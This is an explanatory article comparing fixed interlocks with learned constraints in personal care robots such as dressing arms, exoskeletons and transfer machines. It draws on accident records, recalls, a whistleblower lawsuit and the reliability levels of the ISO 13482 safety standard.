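# Fixed Prohibitions and Learned Constraints in Personal Care Robots

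## What does it mean to forbid a care robot an action?

A personal care robot is a non-industrial robot that directly helps a person in daily life, often by touching them. Examples include powered wheelchairs, exoskeletons that move the wearer's legs, machines that help someone from a bed into a chair, humanoids meant for the home, and robotic arms that feed, dress or wash people. Any of these can injure the person it is helping, so designers forbid certain physical actions, such as pressing on the body above a given force. Such a rule is a prohibition, or ban. In a factory, the simplest ban is on all contact, so the robot stops when a person comes near. A robot that dresses someone has to touch them, so its bans must permit most contact and rule out only the harmful part.

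Designers can enforce a ban on a movement in two ways. They can build a fixed mechanism that stops the movement regardless of what the robot's control program commands, or they can train the program not to command it.

Most of the machines on sale in late 2026 do one narrow job. The Obi3, for example, is a tabletop feeding arm that its user works with a switch. It is a Class I (low-risk) medical device in the United States and competes with the Neater Eater and the Mealtime Partner. *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, Osal and colleagues, 2026) reports no adverse events in a one-week trial in homes, schools and clinics. However, the manufacturer coordinated the study, only 15 of the 42 people who completed it were users of the arm, and a week is too short to find rare accidents. Powered wheelchairs and exoskeletons are also established products,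 as is the Hug, a Japanese machine that helps people move between bed and chair. *Introduction of the Hug Transfer Support Robot* (Morita, Morita and colleagues, 2024) describes how it eased the work of a family caring for a 90-year-old woman. According to AMED, Japan's medical research agency, the maker has launched the Hug in the United States and is preparing for full sales there from fiscal 2026.

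Arms that dress or wash people remain research systems. Home humanoids fall between research systems and commercial products. 1X's *NEO* order page asks for a $200 deposit and lists 2026 as the start of US deliveries. The first private customers are due to receive theirs by the end of the year, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO* brief. Fortune (2026) reported in February that NEO sometimes fell over and did none of the tasks in a newspaper's test autonomously. In June, Fortune (2026) described humanoids that trip as a physical danger to people with limited mobility. The Japan Times (2025) described AIREC, a 150 kg nursing-care humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo, as a prototype. It was still under development in May 2026, according to Humanoid Guide's *Waseda traces 50 years of Waseda humanoid robots development*.

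### From the camera to the motor

A command passes through several programs before the robot moves, and a ban can apply in more than one of them. The dressing robot in *Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is simple enough that we can follow a command from start to finish.

A depth camera above and in front of the seated person measures the distance to each visible point. Software extracts the region around the arm as a cloud of points, with skin and cloth mixed together, and passes it to the policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. This robot uses a learned policy, a neural network that the researchers trained on 210 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot with a hand controller. Fifteen times a second, the policy outputs a short sequence of upcoming positions and orientations for the gripper. A conventional program then compares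 successive point clouds, more than fifty times a second, to estimate how far the person's arm has moved, and shifts the gripper's target to follow. A cap on this shift prevents jerks but also limits how closely the robot can track a fast-moving arm. The motor controller converts the target into joint movements and sets the current in each motor to advance the sleeve, and the camera records the result.

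A learned constraint is a limit on behaviour that training has put into the policy network, with no separate mechanism enforcing it.

A shield is software that checks each action the policy selects and blocks or changes the unsafe ones before they reach the motor controller. Wu, Tong and colleagues built one for feeding and kitchen work (*Embodiment Meets Environment*, 2026). It replaces the joint speeds that the robot's program outputs with the nearest set that meets the limits, in about 0.15 milliseconds.

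An interlock sits further down, at the controller or the motor's power supply. It is a fixed mechanism outside the policy that blocks or stops a movement when a set condition holds, whatever the policy proposed. Sun and colleagues set two conditions of this sort on their arm, a force of 120 newtons at the tool and a momentum of 20 kg·m/s. (Where a failure of such a limit would raise the risk of injury, engineers call it a safety function and grade its reliability.)

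A mechanism near the motor catches the mistakes of every layer of control above it, including a faulty shield. But it also has the least information, because once a command has become a current in a joint, it no longer shows whether the robot is handling a sleeve or a neck.

### Where a ban acts and where it came from

People who call a rule "hard-coded" usually mean both that a person wrote it and that the robot cannot get around it. These properties are separate. The content of a ban can come from people or from data, and the ban can be enforced by the policy that selects the robot's actions or by a mechanism outside it. All four combinations exist, most of them in dressing robots.

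In the familiar case, people write a rule and an outside mechanism enforces it. Wu and colleagues' filter enforces several such rules, including a minimum distance of 10 cm between a person and a robot cutting with a knife. The researchers chose that distance, and the filter applies it to every command.

People can also write a rule and leave its enforcement to training. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, trained a dressing policy on a reward for getting the sleeve up the arm, minus a penalty for force. The penalty is min(1, F/8)², where F is the force in newtons, and it is multiplied by 0.1 in the total. This written formula doesn't forbid any level of force, because training can still favor a forceful action if it moves the sleeve far enough. The penalty also stops growing at 8 newtons, so it is the same at 9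 newtons as at 90. In their trials with people, the researchers also kept a separate cut-off at 18 newtons.

An outside mechanism can also enforce a constraint learned from data. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system from the same group, in which a model learned from real dressing how much force a given movement produces. The model's predictions limit which of the policy's proposed movements the robot may carry out. This is a mixed case, since people still set the force threshold. A ban enforced from outside also need not be absolute. In the version that Hao and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, if every candidate movement exceeds the threshold, the robot carries out the one with the lowest predicted force. Wu and colleagues go further and let a language model propose some of the rules, such as not blocking someone's view of the television.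 Given a perfect description of the scene, the model found roughly nine in ten of the rules that human annotators had listed. The filter treats the model's rules as preferences and relaxes them when they conflict with safety.

Finally, both the content of a prohibition and its enforcement can come from training. The policy in *Dressing in Motion* learned from 210 demonstrations, which contain no written rule about the body. Any gentleness it has comes from the gentleness of the people who steered the robot. The person being dressed held still in every demonstration, so none shows what a careful helper does when the person draws an arm back. The policy also has no force input, so it could at best infer pressure from the shape of the cloth.

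### The cardigan

Consider a robot arm that helps an older woman into a cardigan. She sits with one arm out, the gripper holds the garment at its shoulder, and the robot draws the sleeve over her hand, along the forearm, round the elbow and up. Three bans apply to it:

- never press on her neck above a force limit;
- never keep pulling when her elbow is caught in the sleeve;
- never go on when she says no or pulls away.

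Hao and colleagues' trials come close to this scene, though their twelve participants were 21 to 39 years old. Across 264 trials, the robot drew long sleeves onto people who were moving their arms. A trial ended early if the force passed 18 newtons, if the sleeve made no progress for more than ten steps, or if the participant asked to stop. Each rule is a proxy for one of the bans, though some are better proxies than others.

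The neck ban depends only on things that can be measured. A force reading is compared with a limit, though the limit is hard to choose. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from published forces at which pressure begins to hurt, 100 newtons on the forearm and 60 on the abdomen, and allows 35% of each, or 35 and 21 newtons. The 120-newton limit in *Dressing in Motion* exceeds even the forearm's pain threshold. Force at the tool is not the same as pressure on the skin, but a limit that high looks like protection against a gross malfunction rather than against hurting someone. A sensor at the gripper measures the force there but not which part of the body receives it, so a limit for the neck also requires the neck's position.

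To follow the elbow ban, the robot has to tell a snagged sleeve from one that is sliding over a bent elbow, because both pull. Hao and colleagues note that a slight change in elbow angle can make the garment snag, often out of the camera's view because the cloth covers the joint. In one of their failures, the participant lowered their arm and the sleeve caught beneath the elbow. Across all trials with that movement, the robot covered 60% of the arm on average, compared with at least 84% for every other movement. Their rule about lack of progress is a measurable substitute for the ban, but it has two weaknesses. Each step takes about one second, so the robot can keep pulling for about ten seconds before the rule applies. The rule also can't identify a snag, because the robot can stall for other reasons. In another failure, the gripper turned inward too early and stayed in front of the participant's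 body without making progress. A helper would have moved the gripper there, rather than backing the sleeve off as they would for a snag.

The refusal ban depends on the woman's consent. Pulling on her forearm to put on a cardigan is help if she wants it on, but if she has said no, it may count as restraint in care law, meaning a limit on her freedom to move. The robot can't measure consent directly and can detect only signs of it. In the trials, participants told the researchers when they refused, and the researchers could stop the robot, so the system relied on a person to recognise a refusal.

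Her pulling away is the more awkward sign, because current research on dressing tries to make robots continue through similar movements. Hao and colleagues set out to make the robot keep dressing through movements that do not cooperate, such as scratching an itch, and they used large arm movements to stand in for tremor and spasm. The aim is sensible, since many people who need help with dressing cannot hold an arm still. But an arm that jerks back in a spasm and an arm that jerks back in protest can look alike in a point cloud. Unless something else distinguishes them, a policy that gets better at continuing through spasms also becomes more likely to continue through protests.

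### The case for each side

The first argument for fixed mechanisms is that no one can promise much about how a learned policy will behave in conditions its training did not include. This problem is worse in care because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the people who most need a robot's help appear least in the data, and collecting more means running risky trials on them. They consider learned models for physical care not yet mature. A force cut-off, by contrast, works the same way on the stiff, thin arm of an 85-year-old as on a student's. An inspector can test it without understanding the learned network, and no reward for getting a sleeve on can override it.

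Completing a task is also poor evidence that the robot did it safely. In simulated bathing tests by He and colleagues, the best method completed 102 of 140 trials, but in only 79 did it also touch the right part of the body with a safe force. A general-purpose vision-language-action model (a large network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements), with no training on care, completed one trial, which failed the contact and force check. On this view, the most important prohibitions should not depend on the component whose behavior is hardest to verify.

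The argument for learned constraints is that a fixed mechanism acts only on what its designers thought to measure, and only one of the three bans, the one on the neck, can be reduced to a measurement. Stopping can also cause harm. If the robot halts with the sleeve tight around a bent elbow, the woman is stuck until somebody comes. A policy trained to respect the limit can ease off early, slide the cloth back and try another angle, so that the force never gets near a threshold.

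Hao and colleagues offer some evidence for this. In simulation with moving arms, their force-trained policy covered an average of 64% of the upper arm. A policy with a separate force filter covered 37%, hardly better than the 36% it covered without the filter. They attribute this to the filter having to predict forces from where the arm will be, which is unreliable when the arm is moving. People in the real trials also rated the trained policy's force as more appropriate. The comparison somewhat favors the trained policy, because the researchers had trained it further in the test setting but had not done so for the policy behind the filter. Further training on vision alone raised coverage to 44%. The percentages also measure only how far the sleeve got, not how hard the robot pulled.

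## What harm has powered care equipment done?

We can partly check these arguments against accident records, though most of the records concern machines simpler than a dressing robot. No regulator or researcher attributes an injury in the cases below to a learned policy. The cases show how fixed protections fail, and where better judgement in the machine might have helped.

Exoskeletons and machines that lift people out of bed are robots. Electric beds, mobility scooters and wheelchair motors are powered devices that do what their user commands. A powered wheelchair is a personal care robot in the broad sense, but it counts as a powered device here because its motor only runs at the speed the user sets. Bed rails are passive equipment, with no motor, and more people in these records were killed by them than by any robot.

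### Broken bones in exoskeletons

Injuries from robotic exoskeletons are comparatively well documented because researchers have run many trials with people who have spinal cord injuries. The typical serious injury is a broken bone in the foot, usually without a fall. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a 2024 trial with 161 randomised participants, reports 11 fractures, nine of them unrelated to the study. The other two happened while participants were first standing and stepping in the machine. Both people may already have had undiagnosed heel bone fractures, so the researchers added X-rays of both feet to the screening. After that, the device caused no further fractures.

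Screening doesn't always catch the risk of fracture. In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, one participant broke both heel bones after two familiarisation sessions and one training session. An experienced physiotherapist had screened this person and checked that they could stand for at least 30 minutes, as the manufacturer recommended. The researchers suspect the cause was fragile bone combined with the force at heel strike, which they put at about 36% of body weight, less than healthy bone carries at every step. They also cite an earlier review's estimate that 3.4% of exoskeleton users suffer a fracture.

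Some users can't feel when they have been injured. *Safety and Feasibility of a Novel Exoskeleton for Locomotor Rehabilitation* reports that one participant noticed their left calf was unusually warm and turned out to have a compression fracture of the heel. They had no sensation in either leg, so the researchers could not establish when the bone broke or which of the trial's walking devices broke it.

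As far as anyone can tell, no fixed limit failed in these cases. The machines moved as their designers intended, but the bone was too weak for the movement. The machines had no limit fitted to the individual skeleton, and an exoskeleton has no sensor for bone density. A policy with better judgement would have lacked the same information, and it couldn't have relied on the wearer to cry out. In the veterans' trial, taking an X-ray before anyone put the robot on seems to have worked, although two fractures are too few to prove it.

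Poor fit may also cause injuries. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, a review of stationary gait-training robots, notes that researchers often assume misalignment between machine and leg causes the fractures seen with walking exoskeletons. Among the stationary robots, exoskeletons that strap along the leg caused 5.6 muscle, bone or joint injuries per 100 people, compared with 1.4 for robots that move only the feet, though one study with 31 such injuries may account for much of the difference. If misalignment is the cause, a better policy might help by detecting the unusual resistance that a robot joint should meet when it is out of line with the knee. A fixed torque limit might also help if designers knew where to set it.

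Errors in the control program have also made people fall. According to *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, two participants in one trial fell a total of three times because of programming errors, and another fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. An overhead tether caught them. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* appears to describe the same trial but attributes only one person's fall to programming errors. On either account the fixed protection worked, since a tether holds whatever goes wrong in the software. However, it needs an overhead support, which few homes have.

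These trials probably undercount injuries. Only 36 of the 87 studies in the review of neuromuscular impairments gave any information on adverse events, and five of the 15 studies in the gait-speed review did not mention them.

### Care robots in Japanese nursing homes

The most useful figures on robots in everyday use come from Japan. In late 2020, the Mitsubishi Research Institute's *Research on the Safe Use of Care Robots* (2021) surveyed 1,517 facilities known to have care robots, and 639 replied. Over the previous year, 29 of those 639 (4.5%) had at least one accident that required medical attention, and 89 (13.9%) had at least one near miss.

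Those numbers are easy to misread, because most of the cases involve bed sensors and other monitors, which Japan classes as care robots. One facility described a resident who fell and broke a bone about two weeks after it installed a monitor. The device didn't touch anyone, but the staff weren't yet used to the buttons, the alert was not running, and they noticed too late.

The institute's handbook *Points for Using Care Robots Safely* (2021) gives 27 example near misses, some of which involve contact. A carer pushing a tall man in a transfer machine could not see that his feet stuck out, and his feet hit a door. The wire of a wearable walking aid dug into someone's leg and left the skin red. A bath seat went down while the bather's arm hung over the side, and the bather's hand was nearly caught between the seat and the tub. In interviews for the survey, staff also described residents who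 almost slipped off a transfer machine because they were not fully on it, and a machine with a missing screw.

Carers were operating these machines, so no policy was choosing the movements. In several cases the machines lacked perception. A bath seat that detected the dangling arm could have stayed up. This doesn't settle whether the ban should be fixed or learned, because a learned model could recognise the arm and a simple interlock could then hold the seat. Better judgement in the policy would not replace the maintenance check needed to find the missing screw.

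### Wheelchair motors, scooters, beds and lifts

The SmartDrive MX2+ is a motor that attaches to a manual wheelchair and helps turn the wheels. A separate component, the SpeedControl Dial, lets the user set the speed and stop the motor. In December 2024 the manufacturers, Max Mobility and Permobil, wrote to customers about a circuit-board fault that could keep the motor running or start it without a command. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA RECAL UPDATE* reports 13 injuries. The recall was the second safety recall of a SmartDrive component in less than two years, according to New Mobility's *SmartDriveMX2+ Faces Second Safety Recall*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice advised users to press the face of the dial if the chair kept moving.

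That advice lasted until August 2025, when the companies withdrew every dial, including the replacements from the earlier recall. The FDA's *Recall Alert* explains that the design had been flawed since the product's launch in April 2022. If the electrical connection between dial and motor was intermittent, pressing the dial might not fully stop the motor, and the chair could also start moving with the dial at zero. By 29 July 2025 the companies had reported two serious injuries and no deaths from this fault. The FDA's recall database lists the cause as component design or selection.

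The product had a stop, but it failed. The commands to stop and go travelled through the same dial and connection, so one bad contact could disable both. A policy with better judgement wouldn't have helped much if it ran in the motor and depended on the same signal. A cruder rule that cut the drive whenever the signal dropped out probably would have helped. The stop in this product was fixed but not independent, although people tend to assume that a fixed mechanism is independent.

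Electric scooters have a much worse record. The Association for Technical Aids' *Accident and Near-Miss Information on Care Equipment* covers 75 incidents, collected between April 2023 and March 2025, that Japanese authorities made public. Three- and four-wheeled scooters account for 22 of the incidents and 17 deaths. Most were falls or collisions on roads, and four happened on level crossings. In the second year, four scooters went into water channels, one into a river and one into a rice field. The riders were usually alone, so investigators often could not find the cause.

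Japanese law already limits these scooters to 6 km/h, but a speed limit doesn't control where they go. Better perception might well have saved lives here, because a scooter that recognised the edge of a canal could stop whether the rider had misjudged the edge or fallen ill. As with the bath seat, though, the scooter could use learned recognition and still follow a fixed rule to stop.

The record for beds and lifts is smaller and harder to interpret. In the year to March 2025, one person in Japan died after becoming trapped between the side frame and the leg frame of a powered bed. If the frame was moving, a force limit was either missing or inadequate, but if the person slid into a gap while the bed was still, the hazard was the shape of the frame, which no control program could have removed. The Japanese health ministry's *Serious Product Accidents Involving Assistive Products* lists three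 more cases from early 2021. The backrest of a care bed suddenly dropped and seriously injured a user in their eighties. Two people fell from stair-climbing lifts, and one of them died. The causes were still under investigation when the ministry listed the cases, so it is impossible to say whether a limit failed.

### Bed rails

Portable bed rails attach to an ordinary bed to stop a person falling out or give them something to hold. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counted nine recalls in three years and 18 deaths since 2021. One recall, by Medline in May 2024, covered 1.5 million rails and followed two deaths.

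In nearly every case, a person slips into the bed rail, or between the rail and the mattress, cannot get out and suffocates. CPSC's *Vive Health Recalls Adult Portable Bed Rails* (2026) announced the recall of 122,000 rails in March 2026 after two such deaths. RecallCheck's *Vive Health Bed Rails* (2026) identifies the victims as a 97-year-old man in an assisted living facility in Texas and a 93-year-old man at home in Florida, both in September 2024. A 66-year-old man died the same way in a South Carolina care facility in November 2023, according to AARP, the American association for older people. In 2026 an 89-year-old woman died in a rail made by Xentrawave. CPSC's *Bed Rails* notes that the model did not meet the mandatory US standard.

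A bed rail is a fixed physical limit, and in these cases the limit itself caused the harm. The rail has no software to fail or policy to improve, and it holds a person who is suffocating as firmly as one who is rolling over in their sleep. Care law may also treat it as a restraint. The deaths matter for robots because a robot arm that locks when it detects a fault can trap someone in the same way. An interlock for a machine that surrounds or grips a person therefore needs a safe way to release them as well as a way to stop.

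These totals don't account for how much each device is used. Millions of people sleep beside bed rails and almost nobody has a robot that dresses them, so the totals can't be used to judge which is more dangerous per hour of use.

### Why robots hardly appear in the records

The simplest explanation is that few robots are in use, so even a high risk of accidents might not show up. If each of the 15 users in the Obi3 trial had an 18% chance of an accident during the week, the chance of seeing none would still be about 5% (0.82¹⁵). The trial alone therefore can't rule out an accident rate that no care home would accept.

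In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Private households don't have to report anything. A family can report voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's public reporting program, if they know about it and suspect that the device was at fault.

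Products without a medical purpose fall outside that system. Their manufacturers and sellers must tell the CPSC about defects that could create a substantial hazard, and consumers can report accidents to the commission at SaferProducts.gov. A humanoid sold for household chores would probably come under these rules, even if its owner regularly used it to get out of a chair. Reports of its accidents would then go to a different agency from reports about a medical exoskeleton. The commission also depends on sellers it may struggle to reach. When it warned the public about Pletpet bed rails, which violated the mandatory standard and had been on Amazon until January 2026, the CPSC said the seller had not agreed to a recall.

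In Japan, manufacturers must report serious accidents with consumer products to the government, and the health ministry picks out those that involve care equipment. A second collection contains accidents and near misses that care providers report voluntarily. The Association for Technical Aids' *Accident and Near-Miss Information Collected Through Prefectures* covers 456 reports from April 2023 to March 2025, including 160 about wheelchairs and 40 about monitors that warn staff when a resident wanders. The association explains in *Using Accident and Near-Miss Information on Assistive Products* that this collection is in principle for incidents that the product did not cause, with exceptions for unexplained cases and for obvious wear or poor maintenance. It would therefore contain few reports of design faults in robots.

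Manufacturers don't necessarily hear about problems either. In the Mitsubishi survey, only 7.7% of facilities said they passed near misses on to the manufacturer, and only 10 of the 23 manufacturers that replied had ever heard of an accident or near miss from a facility. Staff also decide what counts as a near miss. One interviewee said that a transfer machine occasionally bumped the toilet door or a wheelchair, but did not consider such small knocks near misses. A researcher measuring how often a robot hits things would need to count them.

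Reports seldom describe the control software in detail, so the lack of any mention of learned policies is weak evidence that they weren't involved in accidents. An accident involving one could be recorded as an unexplained movement.

### What investigators can learn from a robot's log

Even a prompt report may not establish the cause of an injury, as with the heel fracture with no known date. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his colleagues have proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", a data logger similar in purpose to an aircraft's flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) set out a plan to test the idea in staged accidents, using real robots and volunteers playing victims, witnesses and investigators.

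In July 2022, five volunteers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory acted out a care-robot accident with Pepper, a small humanoid on wheels. Two investigators, one an expert in accidents and the other in robot safety, then inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and examined the robot's logs. According to RoboTIPS, the project that ran the event, they correctly deduced the robot's role. The test was relatively easy because Pepper was following a predefined script that investigators could compare with its logs, which they couldn't do with a learned policy.

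A later staged accident shows the limits of a log more clearly. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional warehouse worker, Paul, who wears a powered exoskeleton on his arms. He scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone, a box falls on his face, and he says afterwards that the exoskeleton kept him from raising his hands. The exoskeleton's black box recorded 12 values once a second: signals from the muscles of the upper arms, the resulting commands to the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

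The investigators concluded with high confidence that Paul fell because his exoskeleton lost power, since every value in the log dropped to zero at that moment. The organisers had disconnected it on purpose. The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which counted in Paul's favor, but a fault that day had kept muscle signals out of the record. The log also had only one entry per second, so it might have missed a quick shove.

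The missing signals would have shown what the wearer was trying to do. An investigator would face the same gap if the robot kept pulling on the cardigan and the woman said she had resisted. Forces and joint positions would show how hard the arm pulled. To judge whether the policy should have recognised a refusal, the investigator would also need the camera images, any sound, and the exact version of the network, to run it again on the same input.

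The exoskeleton's failure also shows that fixed stops can be dangerous. In the story, the arms stiffened when the power failed, so Paul could not shield his face and the paramedic could not move Paul's injured arm. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load during a power failure, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. A policy with better judgement would not have helped, because it could not have acted without power.

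### The Figure AI lawsuit

The closest thing to a public dispute over harm from a robot with a learned policy is a lawsuit over a firing. Figure AI, a Californian company, builds humanoid robots for factories and homes and runs them on Helix, its own vision-language-action model. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

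Gruendel alleges that the robots are strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one malfunctioned and left a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges in his complaint that Figure weakened a safety plan after showing it to prospective investors, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for "poor performance" and would refute the allegations in court. Gruendel says the company gave him a different reason at the time, a "change in business direction", according to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired*. He is asking for damages and a jury trial.

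If the account of the refrigerator is accurate, the robot could exert a dangerous force and no limit prevented it that time. The malfunction might have been in Helix, the motor controller or the hardware, and a better policy would have helped only if the fault was in Helix. A force limit at the motors could have protected against more of these faults, although a humanoid that lifts people needs considerable strength to do its work. The lawsuit is not evidence that a Figure robot has injured anyone, and no court had tested any of the claims at trial as of 6 December 2026, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026).

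## What does ISO 13482 require?

Companies that build care robots have had an international safety standard since February 2014, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), or ISO 13482. It defines terms for limits on a robot's movement and sets out a procedure for deciding how reliable each limit must be. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and its standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. European law gives manufacturers a reason to follow a standard once the EU's Official Journal cites it, because a product that conforms to it is then presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, according to the catalogue entry for the European version of ISO 13482, ISO's *Robotics* (2024).

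### Which robots it covers

The 2014 edition deals with three types of robot in particular. A mobile servant robot travels around to perform serving tasks, such as handling objects. A physical assistant robot supplements or augments what its user can do. A person carrier robot transports people to a destination. The standard divides physical assistants by whether they fasten to the body. An exoskeleton is a "restraint type" robot, which means only that the user wears it. A powered walking frame is "restraint-free" because the user can stop the assistance by letting go.

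A dressing arm on a stand doesn't fit neatly into the standard's categories. It doesn't travel or fasten to the body, so it would probably count as a restraint-free assistant. But the person being dressed can't stop the help by letting go, because the gripper is holding a garment that is around their arm.

The standard excludes robots that are medical devices, such as the Obi3 feeding arm and rehabilitation exoskeletons. This exclusion covers much of the equipment in the accident records. According to a note in the standard, its principles can be useful for excluded robots too. Whether a robot is excluded depends largely on what the manufacturer sells it for. An arm marketed as help around the house could be a personal care robot, but the same arm could be a medical device if marketed for people recovering from a stroke.

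### Design first, warnings last

The standard requires designers to address hazards in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard through design, then add protective measures against whatever risk remains, and rely on warnings and instructions last. On the dressing arm, safe design might mean a motor too weak to crush anything, or a gripper that lets the cloth slip when the pull exceeds a certain force. A protective measure might be a force sensor that stops the arm, and the manual might list the people who shouldn't use the arm.

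The order of these measures reflects how much has to go right for each to work. A weak motor stays weak whatever the software does, but a force sensor has to be working, and a carer has to have read the warning. Sometimes, though, warnings and instructions are the only measure available. For example, the instructions are the only place where an exoskeleton's manufacturer can ask for X-rays of the wearer's feet, as in the veterans' trial.

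A policy trained to be gentle doesn't fit easily into this order. The robot's motors can still do harm, and no separate mechanism intervenes if the policy makes a mistake. The most relevant clause is 5.12, on incorrect autonomous decisions and actions, which requires that a robot's wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk. Designers can meet it by making wrong decisions rarer or by limiting the damage they can do. For the ban on pulling when the elbow is caught, designers could train the policy to recognise snags more often or cap the pulling force. The standard sets no maximum error rate for the policy.

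### Limits for a robot that has to touch people

The standard defines several terms that let it cover robots whose job involves contact:

- *Allowed contact* is any touching of the robot that the manufacturer permits.
- A *safeguarded space* is a region in which the robot starts a safety function when it detects a person, a pet or property that needs protection.
- A *protective stop* interrupts the robot's operation and brings its motion to an orderly end.
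- A *safety-related force limit* is the most force that a given point on the robot can exert without creating an unacceptable risk.

A robot that stopped whenever it detected a person could never dress anyone, so ISO 13482 also allows robots to slow down, change path or limit their force in a safeguarded space. This space can move with the person. A designer could therefore define a safeguarded space around the person's neck, slow the gripper inside it, and reserve the protective stop for contact with the throat.

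The standard defines allowed contact as contact the manufacturer permits. The definition doesn't require the woman's consent, so the standard gives little support to the third ban, on continuing after she says no or pulls away. She could have a stop button, which the standard would treat as a control device. BSI, the British standards body, says in its consumer summary that the standard doesn't cover ethical issues.

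Clause 6 sets requirements for the control system, including stopping, speed, force and the limits of the robot's working space. The standard defines a software limit as a restriction in the control system on something such as space, speed or force. A fixed limit can therefore be set in software instead of by a mechanical block or a relay, as long as it fails rarely enough.

IEC 60204-1, an electrical standard that ISO 13482 cites, distinguishes three ways to stop a machine: cutting the power at once, braking under control and then cutting the power, or braking under control and leaving the power on. An arm whose brakes lock when the power is cut would hold the cardigan tight around the elbow. An arm that kept its power could ease the sleeve back, but only if its motors and controller still worked.

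Cutting the power to a two-legged robot can be hazardous because it makes the robot fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". In a bedroom, the robot might fall on the person it was helping. The paper proposes an external supervision system, built from certified components, for a semi-enclosed industrial workspace, but it does not certify how the robot itself responds to a stop command.

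### How reliable must the neck limit be?

ISO 13482 takes its approach to reliability from two machinery standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. ISO 13849-1 grades each safety function from a to e, where e is the most reliable. To find the level a function needs, the designer imagines the robot without that function and considers how badly someone could be hurt, how often or how long they are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way.

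| Injury and exposure | Avoidable under some conditions | Scarcely avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare or brief exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent or long exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare or brief exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent or long exposure | d | e |

Severity is easy to judge for the limit on force against the woman's neck, because pressure there can cause serious injury by closing the airway or the arteries to the brain.

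Guidance in ISO 13849-1 grades exposure by comparing the time someone is exposed with the time the machine is running, so dressing her in a cardigan only once a day does not by itself justify the lower grade. It allows the lower grade only if exposure takes up no more than a twentieth of the running time, or six seconds if dressing takes two minutes. The gripper finishes at her shoulder and is likely to spend longer than that within reach of her neck, so the higher grade is the safer choice.

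The remaining factor is whether the person can avoid the harm. A healthy adult could lean away or push the gripper aside. An 85-year-old with stiff shoulders and one arm in a sleeve probably couldn't, so the required level would be e. Level d might be enough if the designer makes the robot arm slow enough for her to move her head away, or gives her a release she can reliably reach. Because the required level can differ even when the hardware is identical, a limit that was reliable enough for the students who tested it in a laboratory may not be reliable enough for her.

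The performance level applies to the whole chain, from the sensor to the logic to the components that reduce motor force. Engineers usually reach level d with two channels, so that a single fault can't disable the function. The SmartDrive's speed dial, by contrast, depended on a single connection.

A force limit that applies only at the neck depends on more components than a uniform limit, because the robot must also locate the neck. If it does so with a camera and a neural network, both become part of the safety function, and whether the law accepts a learned component there is a separate question. The designer can avoid this by applying the neck's limit everywhere. The robot then does not have to identify what it is touching, but it must pull a sleeve over the elbow with no more force than would be safe against the throat.

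### What level d means in numbers

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The table gives the upper end of each range and what that rate would mean for 10,000 robots that each run 8 hours a day, or 29.2 million hours a year in total.

| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours, fewer than | Dangerous failures a year in 10,000 robots, up to about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 2,920 |
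| b | 10 | 292 |
| c | 3 | 88 |
| d | 1 | 29 |
| e | 0.1 | 3 |

At the highest failure rate level d allows, a single robot would have a dangerous failure about once in 340 years. The 10,000 robots together would have about 29 a year.

A dangerous failure means that the limit would not work if the robot needed it. Nobody gets hurt unless the robot also pushes too hard before someone discovers the fault. Suppose the policy pushes dangerously hard near the neck once in 10,000 hours, and a self-test at the end of each day finds any failed limit. After a failure, the robot works without protection for four hours on average, with a 4 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous push in that time. With 29 failures a year across all 10,000 robots, that comes to about one dangerous push without protection every 85 years. If the self-test ran only once a year, there would be about four such pushes a year.

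A better policy would improve on both figures, because halving the number of dangerous pushes also halves the number that happen when the limit has failed. This is a reason to use a learned constraint as well as a fixed one. But the multiplication is valid only if the policy and the limit fail independently. If both take their force readings from the same sensor, a fault in it could make the policy push too hard and also keep the limit from triggering.

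The level also doesn't measure whether the designer chose the right limit. A cut-off at 120 newtons, like the one on Sun and colleagues' dressing arm, could meet level e and still allow the robot to hurt someone regularly with a force of 110 newtons.

### How much force is too much?

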